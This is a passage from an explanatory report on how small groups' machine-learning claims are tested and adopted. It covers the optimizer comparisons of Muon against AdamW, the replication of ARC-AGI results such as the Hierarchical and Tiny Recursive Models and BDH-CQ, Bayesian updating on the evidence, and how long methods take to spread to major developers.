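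Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 re-evaluation of optimizers in which Schmidt and others had already found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.

Comparing two methods at identical settings can still be unfair, because the best settings differ even between similar optimizers. AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a simpler relative, works best with about 0.6. Small tuning errors can also change the result. When Wen and colleagues set SOAP's learning rate to twice its best value, SOAP lost its lead over Mars, a modified AdamW.

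To give every optimizer a fair chance, they tried a range of values for one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until nothing improved. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch of text per step lowered it to 3.263. By the rule above, those two changes were worth about 20% in compute, as large as the gain from some new optimizers.

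Such a search is cheap only for small models. At the prices used earlier for eight H100s, one run in the smallest of these tests would cost about $4, and one in the largest about $2,900. A hundred trials would cost $400 in the first case and $290,000 in the second. Wen and colleagues therefore found out which settings needed to change with scale, and searched only those at intermediate sizes. For the largest models they predicted each setting h from a fitted curve:

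h(N, D) = a·N^(−A)·D^(−B) + b

They checked the predictions with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

### Complete runs, repeated

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss often drops sharply as they do. An optimizer that is behind halfway through can therefore finish ahead. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase, and also saw methods improve quickly at first and then stall.

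A fair comparison needs a separate, complete run for each amount of text, with its own schedule. Testing four amounts in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8 this way takes 15 units of compute. Reading the four results off the longest run instead takes only 8, but it can produce the wrong ranking.

Repeating the runs guards against luck, and smaller gains need more repeats. In their largest test, Wen and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, 10% more text would lower its loss by about 0.0075. If its loss varies between runs as much as the speedrun's, with a standard deviation of 0.0013, one run with each optimizer would show that difference at about four standard errors. A 2% gain would lower the loss by only about 0.0016, and detecting it at three standard errors would take about 12 runs with each optimizer.

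Repeating runs does not correct for bad tuning, because a dozen runs with the same wrong learning rate will give very similar results. In this example, the tuning tolerance of 0.003 is two-fifths of the difference that a 1.1-fold gain would produce, so for gains of this size, bad tuning is a bigger concern than random variation between runs.

### Larger models and more text

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, but tested only a few of the optimizers on the largest model. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla study recommends. Their hardware was roughly equivalent to 12 H100s.

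They fitted a curve for AdamW's loss against the amount of training text at each model size, and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match each rival optimizer. Both models in a comparison are the same size, so if AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text, it also needs 1.4 times as much compute, apart from the optimizer's own arithmetic.

No optimizer gained more than about 1.4-fold. The best ones all treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, as Muon does. SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, also does this. It rotates the gradient into directions computed from Shampoo's statistics, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. The gains from these matrix-based optimizers fell from up to 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters to about 1.3-fold at the next two sizes. At 1.2 billion, Muon and SOAP gained only about 1.1-fold, no more than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. At that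 size, the lower loss also no longer brought better results on standard tests. AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten tests, and Muon averaged 66.98.

The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but SOAP and a third matrix-based method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. Many developers train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla study recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Someone who tested only at the Chinchilla amount would have recommended Muon to these developers, who might be better off with SOAP.

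### Why Moonshot found a larger gain

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Qiu and colleagues describe this twofold gain as holding steady from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tested overlapping sizes, so scale can't explain the disagreement.

The amount of text doesn't explain it either. Moonshot tested only the Chinchilla amount, and Wen and colleagues found that the gain from matrix-based optimizers grows with more text. On that evidence, Moonshot should have found a smaller gain than they did. Counting text rather than compute could shift the result by perhaps 10%.

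Tuning is the most likely explanation. Wen and colleagues criticise Moonshot for using the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and for comparing unfinished runs. If the shared settings suited Muon better, AdamW would have looked worse than it was. Proving this would require rerunning Moonshot's AdamW models with settings fully tuned for AdamW.

Qiu and colleagues, at New York University, suspected that tuning had also distorted the opposite result, the decline to 1.1. Nobody can afford a full search on a large model, so researchers tune a small one and adjust the settings by rule as the model gets wider. The right rule depends on the optimizer. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, Qiu and colleagues derive these learning rates:

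Adam: η ∝ 1/d_in

Muon: η ∝ √(d_out/d_in)

If a model becomes eight times as wide and its layers keep their proportions, Adam's learning rate should fall to an eighth, while Muon's should stay the same. Someone who applied Adam's rule to Muon would set the learning rate eight times too low and see Muon's advantage fade with size. According to Qiu and colleagues, some large tests of Muon contained this mistake. With the rules they recommend, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were each about 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unadjusted, the gains quickly disappeared.

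They also consider Moonshot's rule, which matched the typical size of Muon's updates to that of Adam's, to be wrong. A bad rule for Muon should have made its gain look smaller, so this correction makes Moonshot's figure of 2 even harder to explain without a weak baseline.

Two other papers give estimates on either side of 1.4. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, which is a gain of 1.11 to 1.18. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits power laws to the best runs with each optimizer and finds a gain of 1.55, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The fitted exponents are nearly identical, which would make the gain roughly constant over the range of scales tested. The interval covers only the scatter of the points around the fitted curves and doesn't include any error from unfair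 tuning.

| Source | Parameters | Muon's gain over AdamW | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 0.4–1.5 billion | 2 | Compute |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Up to 0.8 billion active | 1.55 | Compute |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | 1.4 | Compute |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13–1.2 billion | 1.4, falling to 1.1 | Text |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | Up to 4 billion | 1.11–1.18 | Text |
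| lucaslingle | 4.7 billion | 1.05 (1.2 in steps) | Time |

Muon did better than AdamW in all six comparisons, but even the highest estimate is below the threefold gain that would make it a major advance. Groups that tuned AdamW more carefully tended to find smaller gains, so a 1.1- to 1.5-fold gain is more believable than a twofold one.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran tests at much larger scales, training a model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, with a slight edge for an improved version of SOAP. The lead was clearest with very large batches. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while the other two still trained well at 100 million tokens per step, about six times the batch size in Llama 3's largest run. This is good evidence that the advantage holds at scale, though part of the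 advantage depends on large batches. Khona and colleagues also set the learning rates by matching the size of the updates, the kind of shortcut that Qiu and colleagues criticise.

### One pair of measurements, several forecasts

A developer about to train a model with 70 billion parameters needs to know the gain at that size. Suppose the only evidence is a gain of 1.4 at 0.13 billion parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. The first three curves in the table pass exactly through both points. The last row assumes that Qiu and colleagues are right and that the gain of 1.1 is a tuning error. N is the number of parameters in billions.

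| Assumption | Formula | Gain at 0.52 billion | At 7 billion | At 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain keeps falling as a power of size | 1.4·(N/0.13)^(−0.108) | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Only the part above 1 shrinks | 1 + 0.4·(N/0.13)^(−0.624) | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| The gain levels off | 1.064 + 0.0437/N | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| The gain is constant | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

At 70 billion parameters, the forecasts range from a serious loss to a gain worth hundreds of GPUs in a large cluster. Two data points aren't enough to tell which forecast is right. Wen and colleagues fitted full loss curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text. Their prediction is closest to the forecast in the first row.

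At the intermediate size of 0.52 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.3, which is above all three falling curves. The gain fell slowly up to that size and then steeply. The steep drop begins exactly where they stopped searching for the best settings and started predicting them. They checked the predictions for AdamW with a full search but describe no such check for Muon, so a slightly wrong learning rate for Muon could account for some of the drop.

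Later results also count against the first row. Muon was still ahead at 4.7 billion parameters in lucaslingle's test and at 8 billion in NVIDIA's. Neither result directly refutes the prediction, because NVIDIA's model was trained on at least six times the Chinchilla amount of text. Still, a gain that levels off somewhere above 1 fits the larger tests better than one that turns into a loss.

A fitted curve can also fail because part of the method stops working outside the tested range. Muon's five rounds of multiplication raise a singular value of 0.00001 only to about 0.005, so Muon barely moves the parameters in that direction. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks the singular values in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers they shrink slowly with model size M, as about M^(−0.25), so they would be about a third as large in a model 100 times larger. In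 some late layers they shrink as fast as M^(−0.96), which would make them about 80 times smaller in that model.

The speedrun's version of Muon would therefore stop working properly in those late layers at the largest scales. More rounds or better coefficients would fix this, and DeepSeek-V4 already uses ten polynomials. A developer who tried the speedrun's version on a huge model might have blamed Muon itself rather than the coefficients.

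### When a small test rejects a good method

A tester who demands a large gain at small scale will miss methods whose advantage grows with model size, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. *NorMuon* (2025) describes a more modest case, in which adding a step to Muon evens out the rows of each update. Ordinary Muon needed 6% more steps to match NorMuon on the speedrun's model with 124 million parameters, and 15% more with 350 million parameters. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but a group that tested only the smaller model would have underestimated the gain at the larger size.

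Bad settings can hide a gain at any scale. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests MuonH, a version of Muon that holds the size of each parameter matrix constant. With a learning rate adjusted correctly for scale, MuonH was 1.58 times as efficient as ordinary Muon at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Without that adjustment, it looked competitive at intermediate budgets but then fell to 0.70 times Muon's efficiency.

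Prime Intellect saw its AI agents make this mistake in the speedrun's optimizer track. The agents often tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and one of them stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. In the first round they dropped Shampoo and SOAP, which Prime Intellect thought was premature. By the last round, the best entries from both agents used SOAP for some of the model's matrices.

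Hardware can also bias a test. Another benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two modified versions of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this happened largely because that benchmark's most thorough tests used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while their own tests used at least 400,000. Small batches suit a group with one to eight GPUs, but they produce noisy gradients, and the two Adam variants are good at averaging out noise. With larger batches, that advantage shrinks and Muon does better.

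A small group can correct for some of this. It can retune the settings at each of three or four sizes, run each comparison to the end and publish the trend even if the new method loses at first. In an early test, how the gain changes with size may be more informative than how large it is. A method that starts at 0.9 and rises steadily deserves a larger test more than one that starts at 1.3 and falls.

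However, small-scale tests still can't reproduce some conditions. One of Muon's clearest advantages in NVIDIA's tests appeared with batches of up to 100 million tokens. An entire speedrun in early 2025 used 730 million tokens, enough for only seven batches of that size.

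## Independent replication of claims by small groups

Muon's gain is now fairly well known because several outside groups have tested it. Few new methods get that much attention, and some outside tests provide much weaker evidence than others.

### Four ways to repeat a result

Rerunning the original code shows whether the reported number can be reproduced, but it also reproduces any bug or badly tuned baseline. A new program written separately from the paper's description is unlikely to contain the same bug, and writing it also shows whether the paper left out something essential. If the new program doesn't reproduce the result, though, the fault may lie in that program rather than in the original claim.

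Testing on hidden data guards against a method that suits the public test better than the general problem. Inventors can produce such a method without cheating if they try many versions and keep the one with the best score. None of these tests shows why a method works. Finding that out requires removing or replacing its parts one at a time.

| Test | Main cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Computing time | Anyone, if the authors publish the code and data |
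| Rewriting the method | Days or weeks of skilled work, plus computing time | Researchers with a complete description of the method |
| Hidden data | Building a test and keeping it secret | An organisation that both sides trust |
| Removing parts | At least one full run for each part | Anyone with the code and a larger budget |

The three cases below all concern ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, because the nonprofit ARC Prize keeps some of the puzzles secret and checks selected claims against them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids that follow an unstated rule. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. The scores measure ability on one narrow kind of problem and can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain for language models. The best general models now solve about 98% of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for 50 to 70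 cents a puzzle, according to the newsletter *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*. The small groups claim to reach lower scores with tiny models.

Testing on hidden puzzles can change which of two systems scores higher. ARC Prize (2024) reported that one system solved 62.8% of the public puzzles but 47.5% of the hidden ones, while another solved 58.5% of the public puzzles and 53.6% of the hidden ones.

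### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, published a model with 27 million parameters that solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both far larger models. The team trained its model from random initial weights on about 1,000 puzzles, without any text.

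They credited the design, which they based on the way the brain works at several speeds. The model has a fast module and a slow module, each with its own internal state. With x as the input grid, the updates are

every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

once every T steps: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The fast state z_L works out details while the slow state z_H stays fixed. Then z_H changes, and the fast module starts again from a new position. Both modules run inside an outer loop, in which the model produces an answer and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds its state back in and tries to improve the answer. In training, it receives a correction after every pass through this loop.

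Wang and colleagues reported that this design more than doubled the score of an ordinary transformer of the same size. However, the comparison introduced the two modules and the outer loop's learned stopping rule together, so it couldn't show which had helped.

For *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize ran HRM's published code on its hidden puzzles, then tested which parts of the method contributed to its performance. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in a run that took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved 2% of 120 puzzles, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

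The drop of about nine points from the public score is large but doesn't discredit the claim. The hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are somewhat harder than the public ones, and ARC Prize now accepts a difference of up to ten points. With only 100 hidden puzzles, the 95% interval for the hidden score is about 24% to 42% from sampling error alone. A model that had only fitted the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less.

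The explanation for the score held up less well. The table gives the main results from ARC Prize's ablations, all measured on public puzzles.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Score within about 5 points of the original |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | Gain of 13 points |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
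| Training only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The transformer came that close without tuning of its settings, and it used less compute than the two modules. With a single pass, the two designs performed equally well. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, mainly during training. The paper had described this loop but not emphasised it. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than one trained with a single pass.

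The fourth row of the table affects how to interpret the score. The model trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, but not on the answers it has to find. When it solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a learned label that identifies the puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. ARC Prize concluded that the method amounts to learning each puzzle's rule during training, much like an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which scored 21%.

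Someone who only reran the code would have confirmed the claim and might have built a larger model with two modules, for a gain of perhaps five points. The ablations suggested that the outer loop mattered more than the two modules. Researchers could run them because Sapient had published its code, and twenty variants would cost only about $3,000 if each cost as much as the verified run.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

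Two months later, results from a simpler model supported ARC Prize's conclusion. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced Sapient's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, about a quarter of the original size. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

She kept the outer loop, with up to 16 rounds of improvement, and the alternation between two states, but one state now held the current answer and the other the intermediate work. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes two further changes. Her training traced errors back through more of the steps that led to an answer, whereas Sapient's had used only the last step of each module. She also averaged the parameters over the course of training, which reduces overfitting. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*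 (2026) reports that adding more states made the model worse, with accuracy falling from 87.4% to 77.6% in one test.

Her paper won first place in the paper awards of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and other researchers soon tested the model. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the trained version that ARC Prize had used for verification. They found that a substantial part of its score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. This procedure was inherited from Sapient and could be added to many other models. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) lists the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 7.8%, or about nine of 120 puzzles, and warns that small models' scores on that benchmark differ by only a few puzzles.

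The loop itself may not be necessary either. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that Mithil Vakde, working alone, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU and matched both recursive models on the public puzzles. The code is open, and his model, like the recursive ones, trains on the examples from the test puzzles. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the company Cognizant, reports that much higher score for a transformer with 75 million parameters, in a little over four hours on one H100, including training. Both results are self-reported and come from public puzzles. If they hold up, recursion was one good way to get a high score from a tiny model, but an ordinary design with a suitable layout and training procedure could match or beat it.

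Jolicoeur-Martineau is the only author, but she works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, so the author count doesn't settle whether this was a small group's work. Samsung could pay for far larger experiments than any university, but this work didn't need them. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) cites ARC Prize's figure of $1.76 per puzzle for the Tiny Recursive Model, including training. A run on 100 puzzles therefore costs about $176, and a hundred such runs would have cost under $20,000. By the rules used earlier for companies such as ServiceNow, Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper belongs in the broad count but not in the strict one.

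### BDH-CQ, an open claim

Engdahl and colleagues wrote their paper for Pathway, a company in Palo Alto. In August 2026 they reported that BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters, solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 each. That score is lower than the Tiny Recursive Model's, but the task was harder in one respect, because BDH-CQ had not trained on the examples from the test puzzles. It reads them when it meets the puzzle and stores what it learns in a memory S, without changing its parameters:

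S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

D_t is the t-th example. Once it has read all K examples, the model improves a working state H over several rounds and converts only the last one into an answer:

H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K)

The published equations don't specify U and F. Pathway keeps the update rules, the model's dimensions and the full training recipe secret, and some of the training puzzles are private, so nobody outside Pathway can reimplement the method from the paper.

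Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI and Richard Zhong of New York University reproduced the 29.5% score by sending puzzles to the running system, without access to its parameters. The paper calls this an independent audit, but both are co-authors. A press release from the company (Pathway, 2026) also quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, as saying he replicated the result, and names him among the company's investors and advisers. Nobody without a tie to Pathway appears to have reproduced the result, and nobody has published a version rebuilt outside the company.

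A fully independent check through Pathway's servers could confirm that the system gives the reported answers to public puzzles, but it couldn't show whether the private training data contained similar ones. The paper's tests on ConceptARC, a related collection, don't help much because ConceptARC was part of the training data. The team ran a better test on new puzzles it generated after training. BDH-CQ copied patterns and extended lines without error. It moved a pattern correctly in all 72 cases, but failed in all 72 when it also had to swap two colours. Hidden puzzles chosen by someone else would be even more convincing.

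The cost is less certain than the score. Pathway measured 0.85 seconds on an H200 per puzzle and assumed a price of $3 an hour:

0.85 × $3 / 3,600 ≈ $0.0007

Later in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues compare two settings of the deployed system. One solved 118 of 400 puzzles, exactly 29.5%, at $0.00265 per puzzle, nearly four times the lower cost given earlier. The other solved 111 at $0.00088 per puzzle. The paper doesn't reconcile these costs with the earlier one.

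The difference matters because Pathway's claim is mainly about price. Pathway says BDH-CQ costs about one-eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest setting, which scores 34.2% for about $0.008 per puzzle. At $0.00265, BDH-CQ would cost about a third as much. The comparison also sets Pathway's own hardware cost against a retail price, and a specialised puzzle solver against a general model. Vakde's transformer scored 44% for 67 cents including training, or about $0.0017 for each of the 400 public puzzles. So if the $0.00265 figure is right, an individual's transformer was both cheaper and more accurate than BDH-CQ, though it had the advantage of training on the test examples.

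It is also unclear whether Pathway is still a small group. Analytics India Magazine's *Pathway Claims 11x Lower AI Reasoning Costs With 150M-Parameter Model* (2026) mentions a valuation of $500 million, but the computing budget is the relevant measure here. Pathway's paper states briefly, without data, that early experiments with models from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters followed transformer scaling laws. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 600 billion active parameters on just one token per parameter takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $4.5 million at the rental prices used earlier. If Pathway ran anything like that, it is no longer a small group. If its largest tests were much shorter, they are weak evidence about scaling.

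### Why a good result can go unnoticed

ARC Prize published its analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model 68 days after the paper came out. That was fast, but the circumstances were unusually favourable because the code was public, a run cost about $150, and an organisation with hidden puzzles and its own research staff was interested.

A claim may never be independently checked if the code isn't public. ARC Prize verifies outside submissions only if the full solution is public, runs within 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000. It also tests closed commercial models, but only from companies whose services bring in over $10 million a month. A small company that wants to keep its method secret usually won't qualify either way, so it can't get the verification that would make people take its claim seriously.

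Claims about language-model training are expensive to check, because tuning both the new method and the baseline properly takes many runs, and a single large run can cost thousands of dollars. Whoever pays for a replication gets little in return, since a success only confirms what the inventors reported and a failure may start a dispute about whose settings were wrong. ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 of computing costs for each new high score it verifies, but the refund doesn't cover anyone's time.

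Testers' attention is also scarce. The 2024 ARC Prize contest alone drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. ARC Prize doesn't check most submissions because it lacks the money and staff, and every test of an outside service exposes the hidden puzzles a little. It chose to test the Hierarchical Reasoning Model partly because online discussions of it had drawn over 4 million views. An equally good paper that nobody shared could have gone untested indefinitely. Popularity is a poor guide to which claims to test because it favours bold explanations, and in this case the bold explanation was the part that failed.

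### How often claims survive

Nobody seems to have measured how often small groups' training methods replicate. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 optimizer tests by Wen and colleagues. Inventors had typically claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, but none exceeded about 1.4 times in these tests. Some of the methods did improve on AdamW, but the twofold gains did not replicate. The sample is small and covers only optimizers, and a different team might have tuned some of the new methods better.

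AI agents could do some of the replicating, which would greatly reduce the skilled labour needed. In 2025 Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI built PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The agents had to write each paper's code from scratch and run it, without seeing the original code. The best one met 21% of the grading criteria on average. On a subset of three papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best model. These percentages measure partial progress on each paper, not the share of papers that replicated. The agents tested are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do much better. But an agent can rewrite a method only if the paper describes it, so agents still couldn't replicate BDH-CQ.

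### Updating on the evidence

Suppose a small group claims that its new optimizer halves the compute needed for pre-training. The central estimate used here is that a major advance requires a threefold gain, but a twofold gain is within the range of uncertainty. The optimizer therefore counts as major here if the full gain holds at the scale where developers would use it. The full gain may hold, the gain may be real but smaller, or there may be no gain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each outcome by multiplying its prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if it were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

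Every prior and every chance in the table is assumed, and the remaining rows follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Full gain | Smaller gain | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (assumed) | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Chance of setting a contest record (assumed) | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| **After the record** | 12.5% | 67.5% | 20% |
| Chance that outsiders who rewrite it also find a twofold gain (assumed) | 60% | 20% | 2% |
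| **After the replication** | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Chance of still finding a twofold gain at ten times the compute (assumed) | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| **After the larger test** | 60% | 40% | Under 1% |

For the contest record, the calculation for the full gain is

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.125

A speedrun record nearly rules out a useless method, but it does little to distinguish a twofold gain from a smaller one, because a gain of a few per cent is enough to set a record. Outside replication distinguishes them better because the outsiders tune the baseline themselves. The last test uses ten times the compute of a speedrun, which is still only about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly two million times less than was used to train a leading model in 2024. A method whose gain shrinks at larger scales could therefore still pass, so its assumed chance of passing is as high as 30%.

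If the twofold gain disappears in the larger test, the probability of the full gain drops from 35% to 13%. It stays above zero because, under the table's assumptions, a good method has a 20% chance of failing the test, for instance through a poorly tuned learning rate.

Suppose the outsiders had only rerun the authors' code. A weak baseline in that code would mislead them just as it misled the authors. With assumed chances of 90%, 80% and 10% of seeing the twofold gain again, the probability of the full gain rises from 12.5% to only 17%, instead of 35%.

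The prior matters as much as any of the tests. With an assumed prior of 0.5% for the full gain and 18% for a smaller one, the three favourable results in the table lead to a posterior probability of 27% instead of 60%.

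## How fast a method spreads to other developers

Adoption is good evidence that a method helps, because a developer who trains a large model with someone else's method risks far more than a tester who repeats an experiment. Adoption also takes time, and the adoption lag runs from a method's first publication to its documented use in another developer's model.

### Lags for six methods

The table gives dates for six methods, taken from papers and model announcements. We call a model very large if it was trained with at least as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-J is a small model from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and Moonlight is a mid-sized one from Moonshot. Gopher came from DeepMind and PaLM from Google. The uses listed are the earliest well-documented ones, so a lag would be shorter if there was an earlier, obscure use.

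| Method | First published | First outside use | Months | First very large model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| Rotary position embedding | April 2021 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 2 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | June 2024 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 1 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 1 |
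| Muon | October 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 |
| Gated delta networks | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 | No confirmed date | – |

Qwen3-Next falls just short of the threshold by the 6ND rule, because only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active for each token.

The one-month lag for annealing almost certainly isn't a case of adoption. Meta had to finish pre-training a model with 405 billion parameters and then tune it, so it was almost certainly annealing before the university-led consortium published. Without that row, the lags before a method was used in a very large model are 9, 9, 12 and 26 months.

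Developers also use methods before they write about them. DeepMind could probably have published its Gopher report about nine months earlier, which would have cut the lag for RMSNorm from 26 months to 17.

A more serious problem is that the sample includes only methods that were adopted. Most new optimizers never are, and end up in what Michael Crawshaw called a graveyard. Including them would make the typical wait infinite. The recent lags also look short partly because slow cases haven't had time to appear. By October 2026, only 24 months had passed since Muon's first record, so a method from the same month with RMSNorm's 26-month lag would still be missing from the table.

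The lags are still of some use for judging a method that nobody has adopted yet. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of eventually reaching a very large model, and three-quarters of such adoptions happen within a year, as in the table. If a year passes without one, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.25 / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

A lack of adopters after only three months is almost no evidence that a method is unimportant. Even a long period without known adopters could be misleading, because outsiders don't know when closed laboratories adopt a method.

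### Muon's route to DeepSeek

Muon spread in public, because the developers who adopted it describe their training.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Months since the speedrun record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Speedrun model | 124 million | 0 |
| February 2025 | Moonlight (Moonshot) | 16 billion | 4 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 9 |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | 355 billion | 9 |
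| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 18 |

The date for Kimi K2 is its technical report's date, as listed in *DGA-Muon* (2026), a paper on a later variant of the optimizer. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) reported the release of DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April. In *DeepSeek V4* (2026), Willison thought the Pro version was the largest open model yet, much larger than Moonshot's 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6.

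According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek chose Muon because it converged faster and made training more stable. It kept AdamW for the input and output layers and a few small components, much as the speedrun contestants had done with Adam.

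Three developers have used Muon, but this is weaker evidence for the method than three independent tests would be. DeepSeek took several of its settings from Moonshot's work, and a developer may adopt a method partly because a competitor has just succeeded with it. Still, all three developers could have gone back to AdamW, and Moonshot and Zhipu have since released newer models trained with Muon.

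Refinements have also spread between developers. Attention runs several parallel calculations, called heads, and ordinary Muon evens out the parameters of all the heads together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a version that splits the query parameters by head and updates each part separately. DeepSeek found that this worked better and notes that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had found the same.

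### What OpenAI disclosed in gpt-oss

The companies in the table that adopted Muon are all Chinese and release their models. Closed laboratories rarely reveal what they take from outsiders, but OpenAI published two open models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in some detail. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, with 5 billion active for each token, and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train.

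It uses RMSNorm, rotary embedding and FlashAttention, all from small groups. It also uses YaRN, which adapts rotary embedding to longer texts. YaRN came from researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Geneva and Nous Research, which was then a very small organisation.

The most surprising item is a change to attention that resembles a blogger's proposal. Ordinary attention gives each earlier token i a score xᵢ and converts the scores to weights with a function called softmax:

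wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Evan Miller, who develops statistics software, considered this a bug. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

Suppose three earlier tokens each have a score of −5. Softmax gives each a weight of one-third. Miller's version gives them about 2% in total, so the head contributes almost nothing. Miller hoped this would remove the extreme values that make models hard to compress. He ran no experiments. After giving up on formatting a paper, he published a blog post that asked readers to test the idea.

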